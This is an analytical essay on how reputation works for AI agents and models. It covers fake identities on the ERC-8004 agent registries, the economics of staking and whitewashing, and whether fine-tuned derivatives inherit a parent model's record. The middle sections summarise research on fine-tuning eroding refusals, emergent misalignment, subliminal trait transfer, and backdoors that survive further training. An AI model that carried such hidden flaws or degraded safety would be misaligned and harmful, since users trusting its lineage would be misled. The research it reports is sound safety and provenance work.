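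Friedman and Resnick discuss charging newcomers an entry fee, which lets people trust them immediately but keeps out anyone who expects to earn little. They also discuss having an intermediary give each person a single pseudonym that they can never replace, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't know who has which one. An operator could still run a thousand agents under one such pseudonym, but they would all share its record.

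### One party behind many names

An operator can also use many names at once, for example to praise its own product. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines whether a computer can tell how many separate parties it is dealing with if no central authority vouches for them. The computer could give every name a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a minute to solve, but someone with the power of ten machines could then pass as ten people. If the puzzles don't all arrive at once, one machine can solve them in turn and pass as any number of people. Asking accepted members to vouch for new ones fails once enough of the accepted members are fake. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, one party can always pose as several except under unrealistic assumptions.

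*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no useful formula for computing reputation from ratings can resist fake names, or Sybil identities, if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of who rated whom and gives no participant a special role. An attacker could use fake names to build a replica of the entire network of ratings. One of those names would occupy the same position as the most trusted real participant, so the formula would have to give both the same score.

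Asymmetric formulas can avoid this problem. They measure trust outwards from a particular participant, so a replica gains nothing unless real participants have linked to it. To resist Sybil identities, a rating service therefore has to decide whom to trust first.

### Selling a good name

A restaurant's owner can sell its name to a new chef, and diners may not notice. In *What's in a Name?* (1999), Tadelis shows that good names have a market price when customers cannot see such sales, and that bad businesses buy them too. If only good businesses bought good names, customers would trust those names so much that bad businesses would also want them.

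Such sales make it harder to predict quality, but they can discourage cheating. An opportunist about to retire normally cheats in the last month, because cheating brings $15 and delivering brings $10. If a clean name sells for $8 and a spoiled one for nothing, delivering the last item and selling the name brings $18. Tadelis's *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002) finds that, with a market in names, old owners have as much reason to work hard as young ones. It also finds that society can be worse off if customers see the sales.

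When names are traded, good ones do not reliably go to competent firms. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, competent firms tend to buy average names, which they can improve. A very good name is more attractive to an inept firm, which can profit from it while it declines.

### When a record is worth betraying

Gatta and colleagues combine whitewashing with theft in a model of an agent that handles other people's money. The agent's record has a rating and a maturity, which measures how much evidence supports the rating. Together these determine v, the amount of business customers entrust to the agent each period.

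An honest agent earns a fee, f, on each dollar of business and pays for the effort of doing good work. A dishonest one takes a share, θ, of the money and then starts again with a poor record. Restarting costs κR. The market may also require a deposit, or stake, equal to a share κS of the business, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Cheating therefore brings

(θ − κS)v − κR,

while honest work brings fv, minus the cost of effort and of tying up the stake.

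Suppose the agent can take half the money, the fee is 5% and restarting costs $10. With $100 of business and no stake, cheating brings 50 − 10 = $40 and honesty brings $5. A stake of $35, or 0.35 of the business, removes the difference. The table leaves out the agent's effort and the cost of tying up the stake.

| Business per period | Immediate gain from cheating instead of being honest, with no stake | Stake that removes the gain |
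|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$1 | None |
| $50 | $12.50 | 25% |
| $100 | $35 | 35% |
| $1,000 | $440 | 44% |

A better record brings the agent more business, which increases both the fees it would lose by cheating and the money it could take. If good work costs the agent $2 per period, the required stake at $100 of business rises from 35% to 37%.

These figures ignore the future. To include it, let β be the value today of a dollar earned next period. A steady fee of f per dollar of business is then worth f/(1 − β) in total. For records that change very slowly, Gatta and colleagues find that, without a stake, a better record makes cheating more tempting when

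θ > f/(1 − β).

With a 5% fee and half the money at risk, the agent's future fees are worth as much as it can take by cheating when β is 0.9. Suppose a new name attracts only $1 of business. If β is 0.8, the agent stays honest while it handles less than about $39 per period and cheats if it handles more. At $100, its future fees are worth $25, much less than the $50 it can take. If β is 0.95, those fees are worth $100 and the agent never cheats, however large its business becomes.

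The one-period threshold can therefore be too high. At $100 of business, even the agent with a β of 0.8 needs a stake of only about 15%, because cheating would also cost it most of its future fees.

Gatta and colleagues also compare an agent that must start again after cheating with one that keeps its old name. If the agent that keeps its name also keeps part of its record, it has more business left after cheating, so cheating is more attractive. Their numerical results generally agree. Whitewashing is therefore less of a problem when new names attract little business, as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

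A stake also has a cost, because it ties up money that the agent could invest elsewhere. An agent that could earn a good return on that money has less reason to stay honest. When the return is high and the agent has a lot of business, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting. However, Gatta and colleagues find that if records change slowly and honest work remains profitable, a larger stake does not make any honest agent start cheating. A larger stake also leads honest agents to put less effort into their work, because extra business becomes less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

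The model assumes that misconduct always damages the agent's record and that agents cannot fake their ratings. It fits an agent that runs off with a customer's money much better than one that gives slightly worse tax advice.

### What happened on the ERC-8004 registries

Public registries of AI agents offer a test of how reputation works when names are easy to replace. They follow ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains. An identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing its services. A reputation registry records ratings, and a third registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

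In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They downloaded the files these records pointed to and traced payments. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings, but no working registry of independent checks.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
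|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The reputation registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but anyone else can rate it without having used it. Some reviewers may have used an agent without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent any payment of the kind agents there commonly use.

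To find coordinated reviewers, the team traced which account first funded each reviewer's account and flagged groups whose money came from the same original source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because a company that sets up accounts for its customers could be the first source of money for many unrelated people. The largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which strengthens the case for coordination.

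Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think much of the activity was automated rating rather than customers' opinions. Most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base have no score left once the flagged ratings are removed.

Even sincere ratings are hard to combine. Some reviewers used a scale from 0 to 5, others used one from 0 to 100, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry can average all of these into one number.

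Adding a rating on Base cost about a quarter of a cent, and a single rating was enough to lift the typical agent's score above 90. The median agent there had received only 70 cents in payments, so there was little to steal, but this was still 259 times the cost of a rating. The registries have no central authority and names are nearly free, so they meet Douceur's conditions almost exactly. Ethereum's specification warns that Sybil identities can inflate ratings and relies on other services to assess the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

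### When the software behind an identity changes

Ethereum's ERC-8004 specification attaches ratings to an agent's ID number. The owner can edit the agent's file or transfer the number to someone else without resetting the ratings. The specification recommends, but does not require, that the file state a version for each service address, and that version may describe the communication protocol rather than the model. An owner can therefore replace Claude with a cheaper model at the same address without having to record the change.

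In the online discussion of the *ERC-8004* standard, one developer points out that nothing checks whether a running agent matches its published description. Another objects that ratings will mislead buyers because an agent may not produce the same results after a sale.

The registries make a change of owner easier to see than a change of model, though a customer would usually learn more about the agent's next answer from a change of model. When someone transfers an agent's number, the registry clears the agent's payment address and records the transfer publicly. Tadelis's argument suggests that an owner who plans to sell has a reason to keep the record clean, though a visible sale may bring a lower price.

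Xiong and colleagues found thousands of transfers, but the large batches they traced were platforms giving new identities to users. Those batches are not evidence that people were buying reputations.

### Would the proposed repairs work?

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each kind of rating, a median instead of an average, and a limit on the influence of reviewers who share a funding source. They would also require proof of payment or of a completed task. The first two changes would make honest ratings easier to use. Proof of payment would exclude many empty ratings, but an operator with several accounts can pay itself and lose only the transaction fees.

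*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) is designed to limit losses without identifying the fake agents. Each link from one agent to another limits how much money can be at risk across it, and a payment can go through only along chains of links with enough room. Apart from the first links, which the system provides or newcomers buy, trust grows only when one agent pays another and then reports a good outcome. Suppose honest agents have only two links to a fraudster's group, each with a $10 limit. Even if the group creates 10,000 more names that all trust one another, honest agents cannot have more than $20 at risk. A good outcome frees the room on a link for another payment, while a bad one uses it up permanently.

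This is the kind of asymmetric method that Cheng and Friedman's result leaves open. It needs some agents to be trusted from the start, so Zhang and colleagues assume a set of trusted founding agents. A new provider pays one of them for its first link, which means newcomers still pay dues. Approving a typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is too much for many of the tiny payments agents make. The method limits the damage from a change of model but doesn't reveal the change, and existing trust remains until customers report a bad outcome.

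Cairn, the rating service built by Chard and colleagues, lets ratings fade so that outdated ones do less damage, but bad ratings fade as fast as good ones. After nine days, a rating keeps an eighth of its weight. In simulations, agents that had turned bad gradually came back into use and then drew bad ratings again. An operator may not need a new name if waiting works almost as well. Cairn also leaves unrated agents out of its recommendations until it has enough evidence about them, which is another form of dues.

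Other proposals try to make the history more reliable. *The Agent Record* (2026), an unfinished Internet Engineering Task Force draft, describes a log of each agent's history that independent witnesses sign at regular intervals, so an operator could not secretly delete a bad entry or invent an old one. Customers could also check that the same cryptographic key had signed throughout, but a key does not identify the model that produced the work. The draft acknowledges that the operator still has full control over the agent. The log also doesn't stop the operator from abandoning it and starting another.

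Hu and colleagues propose tying an identity to its exact configuration and resetting the record after any change. This would deal directly with changes of model, but each reset would turn an established agent into a newcomer. If newcomers have to give up $5.56, as in the earlier example, an honest operator would pay that after every improvement and might put off useful updates to avoid it. Carrying over part of the record after fresh tests would reduce this cost.

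A stake can stay in place through an update and doesn't depend on customers remembering the old name. The owner loses the money if the model steals or misdirects payments, so the owner has a reason to test a new model before using it. Making new identities more expensive, for example by requiring a registered company such as an A-corp, would also help by raising κR.

But somebody has to decide when the owner forfeits the stake. This may be simple if an agent takes a payment and delivers nothing, but it is much harder if a bookkeeping agent gives poor advice, especially if the customer discovers the error a year later, after the owner has withdrawn the stake. ERC-8004 leaves the rules for forfeiting stakes to whoever provides the independent checks.

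## Should a fine-tuned model inherit its parent's reputation?

An operator who can't buy a good reputation may be able to use the parent model's instead. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama, fine-tune it on legal documents and release it as a legal version of Llama. People who trusted Llama may then trust the new model before anyone has tested it. Whether they should depends on how much of the parent's behaviour survives fine-tuning, and on whether they can find out which model the parent was.

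### How much safety training survives

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken this training even when the new examples are harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts that both fine-tuned models gave more harmful responses than the originals.

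In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of four open-weight models on up to five kinds of harmless data, producing 16 derivatives. They then gave the parents and derivatives the same seven sets of harmful requests. Fifteen of the 16 derivatives refused less often than their parents. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Parent | Parent's refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
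|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on maths data did little damage to refusal rates, while fine-tuning on general instructions lowered them by at least 26 points in every model. Code data had almost no effect on Qwen but cut the smaller Llama's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. Someone who knew only that a model was safe before training on code could not have predicted which of these would happen. Each figure comes from a single run with one training recipe, so the small differences mean little.

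According to explanations summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), further training can easily disturb a model's safety training because safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safety training lasts longer when its examples are unlike the later fine-tuning data. The maker of a derivative seldom knows what safety examples the parent's developer used, and so can't easily tell in advance how much of the safety training will survive.

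General tests can also miss the damage from fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its decisions improved, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points, to 87.5%. But when they gave it prompts designed to draw it into unfair lending, it refused none of them, and 96% of its answers contained justifications based on traits such as sex or religion. The parent had refused only 8% of the same prompts, and 67% of its answers contained such justifications, so the fine-tuned model had inherited much of the fault and fine-tuning made it worse.

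Whether a fine-tuned model appears more or less harmful than its parent can depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model fine-tuned on school maths problems that was clearly less harmful than its parent on one set of test questions and more harmful on another.

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several families of medical models with their parents. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its parent on every safety measure. A buyer therefore can't tell from a label such as "medical"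 whether fine-tuning has made the model safer.

Most of these comparisons use models made by researchers or specialist teams. But Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that the public had uploaded to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Their sample favoured well-documented models and included some that people had made unsafe on purpose. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower than it on safety. One of the eight is actually its ancestor, the unfinished model from which Meta made the Instruct version. The other seven lost 3.1 points on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 6. One derivative, built for cybersecurity work, was slightly less safe in general but 16 points better on cyber misuse. Four models related to Qwen3-1.7B were no less safe than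 it on average.

### Traits that pass down unnoticed

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. Before the model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, none of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. Afterwards 40.7% were, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A bank that tested such a model only on financial questions could miss much of the problem.

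The parent may still offer some clues about how a derivative will go wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the parent's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a question. The activations helped predict which questions the derivative would answer badly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Outsiders can make such predictions only if they have the parent's weights.

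Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats.
2. Have it continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone.
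4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes picks cats, and may answer like a cat, although its training data never mentions cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a version of Qwen. It generally appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, so it seems to depend on similar weights rather than on a hidden meaning in the numbers.

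*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning. That would make it much less of a concern for models whose makers retrain all the weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the results with GPT models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits often transfer together, so a tester who looks only for the teacher's exact trait could miss a similar one in the student.

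Derivatives can inherit security weaknesses too. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models share some of their parents' vulnerability to prompts that get around safety training. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a hidden flaw that researchers had planted in a model still worked in more than 90% of tests after further training on clean data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tried many more combinations and found that later fine-tuning could erase a planted flaw, weaken it, leave it intact or redirect it into different behaviour.

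A parent's safety training can therefore fade while its weaknesses remain. This makes a good record harder to pass on than a bad one.

### How complete are the family trees?

People can use a parent's record only if they know which model the parent was. Hugging Face lets uploaders name it in the base_model field. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) analysed a July 2025 snapshot of about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded parent-child links. The links cover fine-tuning, merging, quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save space) and adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a model). A merged model has several parents, so the records form a network rather than a tree.

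Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 models tagged as derivatives of four small parent models, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

Uploaders fill in the base_model field themselves, so a model that declares no parent may still have one. The July snapshot has about 1.6 links per model, but this average doesn't show how many models have none. Many models also lack a record of their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) started with the models on the site that had at least one "like" in August 2025 and used the base_model field to add their ancestors. It could link only 39,942 of the resulting 152,246 models (26%) to a training dataset listed for the model or one of its ancestors.

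Credit also tends to disappear further along the chain. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 5.75% of applications using models with a proper copyright notice had kept the notice. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of model publishers and 31.4% of model users had been able to trace the lineage of a model they wanted. About a quarter of each group blamed inconsistent names.

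### Recovering a missing parent

If a model's weights are public, researchers can use them to look for its parent. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights remain much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) uses these distances to work out which models are related. Distance alone can't show which of two models came first, so the method also uses the number of unusually large or small weights, which tends to change in a consistent direction during training. An algorithm then finds the family tree that best fits both kinds of evidence.

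The method rebuilt a graph of more than 500 models, but it assumes that each model has only one parent and that all members of a family share an architecture. It therefore can't properly represent a merged model, or link a distilled model to a teacher with a different architecture. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes mapping all public models in a similar way, but says that most of this map is still unknown.

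When the suspected derivative is available only through an API, an auditor can compare its answers with the parent's. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a suspected parent and a group of models that are known to be unrelated to the suspect.
2. Send the same prompts to all of them and record the next token each one produces.
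3. Count how often the suspect's token matches the suspected parent's, and how often it matches each unrelated model's.
4. Test whether the suspect agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every unrelated model. Use a stricter threshold than for a single comparison, because each extra comparison is another chance of a false result.

The unrelated models are necessary because all language models agree on many easy tokens. Suppose the suspect matches its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the most similar unrelated model on 500. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. A gap between 510 and 500 could easily be due to chance.

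Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. It found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The second figure would be lower in a search where few of the models are related. Suppose a test catches 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. A developer who checks 1,000 models, 20 of them derived from its own, will correctly flag 17 and wrongly flag 49. A positive result in such a search is a reason to investigate further, but it is much too weak to support a public accusation.

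More recent methods use information that may be available only to the parent's developer. *Stemma* (2026) requires the parent's scores for each possible next token, but only ordinary text from the suspect. It assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the order of the parent's training examples, because models tend to retain later examples more strongly than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model has no connection with their order, so a suspect that also reproduces the later ones better is unlikely to do so by coincidence.

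These tests look for similarities that survive a change, unlike the tests that detect changes in a served model. They can show where a model came from, but a derivative can pass all of them and still no longer refuse most of the requests its parent refused.

### What a signature can prove

A developer can make a model's ancestry easier to check by signing the model's files. *Sentry* (2025) explains how. The publisher uses software to compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a secret key. A public log can record the signature. Anyone who downloads the model can then recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one.

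The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a standard format for such signatures. NVIDIA announced in July 2025 that it uses this format for all the models in its catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step, so an operator can skip it.

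A valid signature proves that a file is the one its publisher released. If someone fine-tunes or compresses the model, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches, so they have to sign the new file themselves. They could include the parent's hash in a signed statement, but a dishonest developer could leave it out. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is still no efficient way to tie signed claims about training data to the models trained on it.

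### Three ways a name can mislead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that soon became famous. It also released six much smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning versions of Qwen and Llama on text R1 produced. Their full names, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, describe this fairly well.

Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, lists R1 and its distilled versions under the shorter name deepseek-r1, which has had 69 million downloads. The default download is a distilled model of 5.2 gigabytes. The real R1 takes up 404 gigabytes, and users have to add "671b" to the name to get it. Ollama explains this on its page but doesn't say how many of the downloads were of each size.

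The small model behind the name has also changed. In May 2025, Willison noticed in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528* that the command for the 8-billion-parameter version had begun to fetch a model based on Qwen3, where a week earlier it had fetched one based on Llama. He asked the new small model and the full R1 to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and the full model did much better. Judging R1 by the small model's drawing would have meant underestimating it, and anyone who installed the small model because of R1's benchmark scores would probably have been disappointed.

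Whether these small models descend from R1 depends on the definition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights. By that definition, the small models descend from Qwen and Llama, and R1 was only their teacher. The short name includes the teacher but omits the parent, even though a weakness in Qwen's weights may well have carried over to the models built on it. Subliminal learning from R1 seems unlikely because R1 has a different base, but the small models could still learn anything that R1's text openly contained.

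Meta uses its licence to keep the parent's name visible. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires anyone who distributes a model made from Llama to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name and display "Built with Llama". The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the rule. Meta says the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not allow people to use outputs to train other models.

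Under the licence, all goodwill from the use of the name also belongs to Meta, while Meta provides Llama "as is", without any warranty. Meta's name benefits if a hospital likes another developer's medical version of Llama, but it may suffer if that version gives dangerous advice, and Meta can't repair the other developer's copy. The naming rule therefore lets users know which model a version came from, but could give them too much confidence in how it behaves. Putting the parent in a required field instead of the name would give users the same information with less risk of overconfidence.

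Makers don't always follow the naming rule. In the Hugging Face discussion *Consider renaming the model*, a user quotes the Llama 3.3 licence's naming clause to a model's maker. DeepSeek built its largest distilled model on Llama 3.3 but called it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with "Llama" near the end. Willison also noticed that DeepSeek had released its Llama-based models under the much looser MIT licence, and doubted that this was compatible with Meta's terms.

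Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own new model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials did not name the model's parent, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After people pointed this out, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Dataconomy reproduces a post of 20 March in which Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. The account also confirmed that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

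Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing base models on coding knowledge and other measures, then trained it further on a large collection of code and on simulated programming sessions. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot, which made Kimi K2.5. The European Commission would normally treat a modifier as the new model's provider at one-third of the original developer's amount. Nobody outside the companies seems to have checked Robinson's figure.

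Robinson argued that the extra training is why Composer 2's test results differ so much from Kimi's. This is a fair reason not to judge Composer 2's coding by Kimi's scores. But Composer 2 may still have Kimi's other habits or weaknesses, and the scores in *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) can't show whether it does, because they all measure programming. The next version, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi's weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

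### Discounting an inherited record

A file with the same hash as the parent's contains the same model, so the parent's record applies in full wherever the surrounding software is similar. Once someone changes the weights, how much the record should count depends on the property being assessed.

| Property | If the parent's record is good | If the parent's record is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Past training data | It still applies, because it is part of the derivative's history | It still applies |
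| General knowledge and ability | Use it as a first estimate and run a short test | Use it as a first estimate, since fine-tuning may have helped |
| Refusals, honesty and fairness | Give little credit until someone retests them, including on unrelated topics | Expect the problem to remain or get worse |
| Resistance to attacks and hidden flaws | Give little credit until someone retests it | Assume the weakness remains until tests suggest otherwise |

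Even general ability can drop after fine-tuning, so it needs to be tested. The seven public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in Han and Takahashi's sample lost an average of 9 points on knowledge and reasoning. Seth and colleagues' medical derivative of a larger Llama lost only 2 points on medical questions, but its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87% to 57.5%.

A buyer can make a first estimate of a fine-tuned model's refusal rate by subtracting the average loss among similar derivatives from the parent's rate. The 16 derivatives in Seth and colleagues' main comparison lost about 23 percentage points on average. Llama-3.1-8B refused 80% of harmful requests, so the first estimate for an untested derivative of it would be about 57%. Knowing the training data helps, because derivatives trained on maths lost an average of 3 points, while the rest lost 30. These averages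 come from one training recipe, and the public models that Han and Takahashi tested seem to have lost much less on a different set of measures.

Because the losses vary so much, the estimate is mainly useful for deciding how urgently to test. Testing the derivative on only 100 varied requests would usually give its refusal rate to within about 10 percentage points. After that, the buyer has little reason to rely on the parent's rate. Seth and colleagues also recommend measuring each derivative instead of inferring its safety from the type of fine-tuning.

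A flaw in the parent should count against its descendants as a reason to test them, and the tests should be able to clear them. Suppose 60% of derivatives keep a certain flaw, and a test detects it 90% of the time when it is there. Before any test, a buyer should put the chance that a given derivative has the flaw at 60%. After one clean test, the chance falls to

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.13,

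or 13%. A second clean test brings it down to 1.5% if the two tests are independent. A test this good is realistic only when testers know what to look for, which is why people who find a flaw in a parent help its descendants' users by describing it.

The flaw should count only against models that branched off after it arose. If the parent's developer introduced it in a June update, it shouldn't count against a derivative of the May version. If it dates from the original training run, the parent's older derivatives may have it too. When a flaw is first found in a derivative, testing the parent shows whether the warning should extend to the parent's other derivatives. In the lending example, the parent already gave biased justifications in two thirds of its answers, so its other derivatives would need the same test.

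The same comparison helps assign blame. The parent's developer could have prevented a flaw that was already in the parent. The derivative's maker is responsible for any flaw that fine-tuning added, and for releasing the model without testing for publicly known flaws. Permanently counting an inherited flaw against every descendant would remove the maker's reason to fix it, since a repaired model would have the same bad reputation as an unrepaired one.

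*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card for each open model. The card would state that its safety results apply only to that release, and anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace it. This would stop them from claiming the parent's good record as their own, but if they replaced the whole card, warnings about known flaws could be lost along with the outdated test results. A new card should therefore keep the parent's warnings until someone has tested the new model for those flaws.

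Such warnings can reach users only if the developer of the derivative names its parent model. If someone discovered a hidden flaw in Kimi K2.5 tomorrow, programmers who use Composer 2 could ask Cursor whether Composer 2 still had it. Before 20 March 2026, most of them would not have known to ask, because they did not know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5.

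## Can the developer's reputation stand in for the model's?

A newly released model has no track record, but the company that made it usually does. People who trusted Anthropic's last model may trust the next one for that reason alone. A company that expects this has a motive to take care with every model.

### What the company stands to lose

When customers leave, a model's developer suffers a loss that the model version itself does not. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, work out how much a firm must stand to lose before customers can trust it without help from the courts. The firm they describe can make a good product or a worse one that costs less to make and looks the same until someone uses it. If the firm sells the worse product as the good one, all customers hear about it by the next period and never buy from the firm again.

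Repeat business keeps this firm honest only if customers pay a premium above cost, which the firm will lose if it cheats. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of the good product, the firm earns nothing on future honest sales, so it loses nothing by cheating.

Suppose a developer charges for each ledger its model processes. A careful model costs the developer $1.00 per ledger and a careless one costs 60 cents, so cheating saves s = 40 cents. Customers take a year to notice. Let P be the premium and r the yearly interest rate. A premium of P every year from next year onwards is worth P/r, so if the firm sells the same amount either way, honesty pays when P/r > s, or

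P > rs.

At 10% interest, the premium must be more than 4 cents. The developer has a reason to be careful at a price of $1.05 but not at $1.02, and customers who know its costs should distrust the lower price.

The premium depends heavily on how quickly customers notice. If they take a month, interest over that period is about 0.8% and a third of a cent is enough. If they take five years, interest is 61% and the premium must be over 24 cents. So reputation gives a developer much less reason to prevent slow, hidden harms than to prevent errors that users see at once.

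Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing sales needs a smaller premium today, because it has more future business to lose. Money that the firm can't recover if customers leave also works as a deposit. For example, a developer could resell its chips but couldn't recover the cost of training a model.

The argument requires that customers know who made the product, that a cheating firm can't return under a new name, and that nobody knows in advance when the firm will close. David Kreps argued in a 1990 essay on corporate culture that a firm's reputation can also outlast its managers. If outsiders can tell whether managers follow the firm's known principles, each generation of managers has a reason to follow them, because the firm's name would otherwise lose value.

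### One name on several models

Selling several products under one name, which economists call umbrella branding, can strengthen the developer's incentive not to cheat. Suppose the developer sells four models in equal amounts and cheats on one. If customers then abandon all four, the developer saves 40 cents on one ledger but loses the premium on all four models, so a premium of just over 1 cent is enough to deter cheating.

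This works only if customers treat a failure in one model as evidence about the others. If the accountant's complaint about Haiku doesn't make anyone less willing to use Fable, the shared name adds no protection. It also doesn't help if the developer cheats on all four models at once, for example by cutting the budget of a team that tests every model, because the savings also quadruple and the required premium returns to 4 cents.

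### One name shared by several companies

A name can also cover many independent producers. In Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by the group's past. A member who behaves badly bears only part of the damage to the group's reputation. After a scandal, new members may inherit so much distrust that they gain little by behaving well, and the bad reputation can continue long after the original offenders have left.

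Suppose ten companies host the same open-weight model and customers can't tell them apart. If one host secretly runs a cheaper version and bears only a tenth of the lost business, the premium needed to keep it honest rises from 4 cents to 40 cents. Better information about individual hosts would lower that premium.

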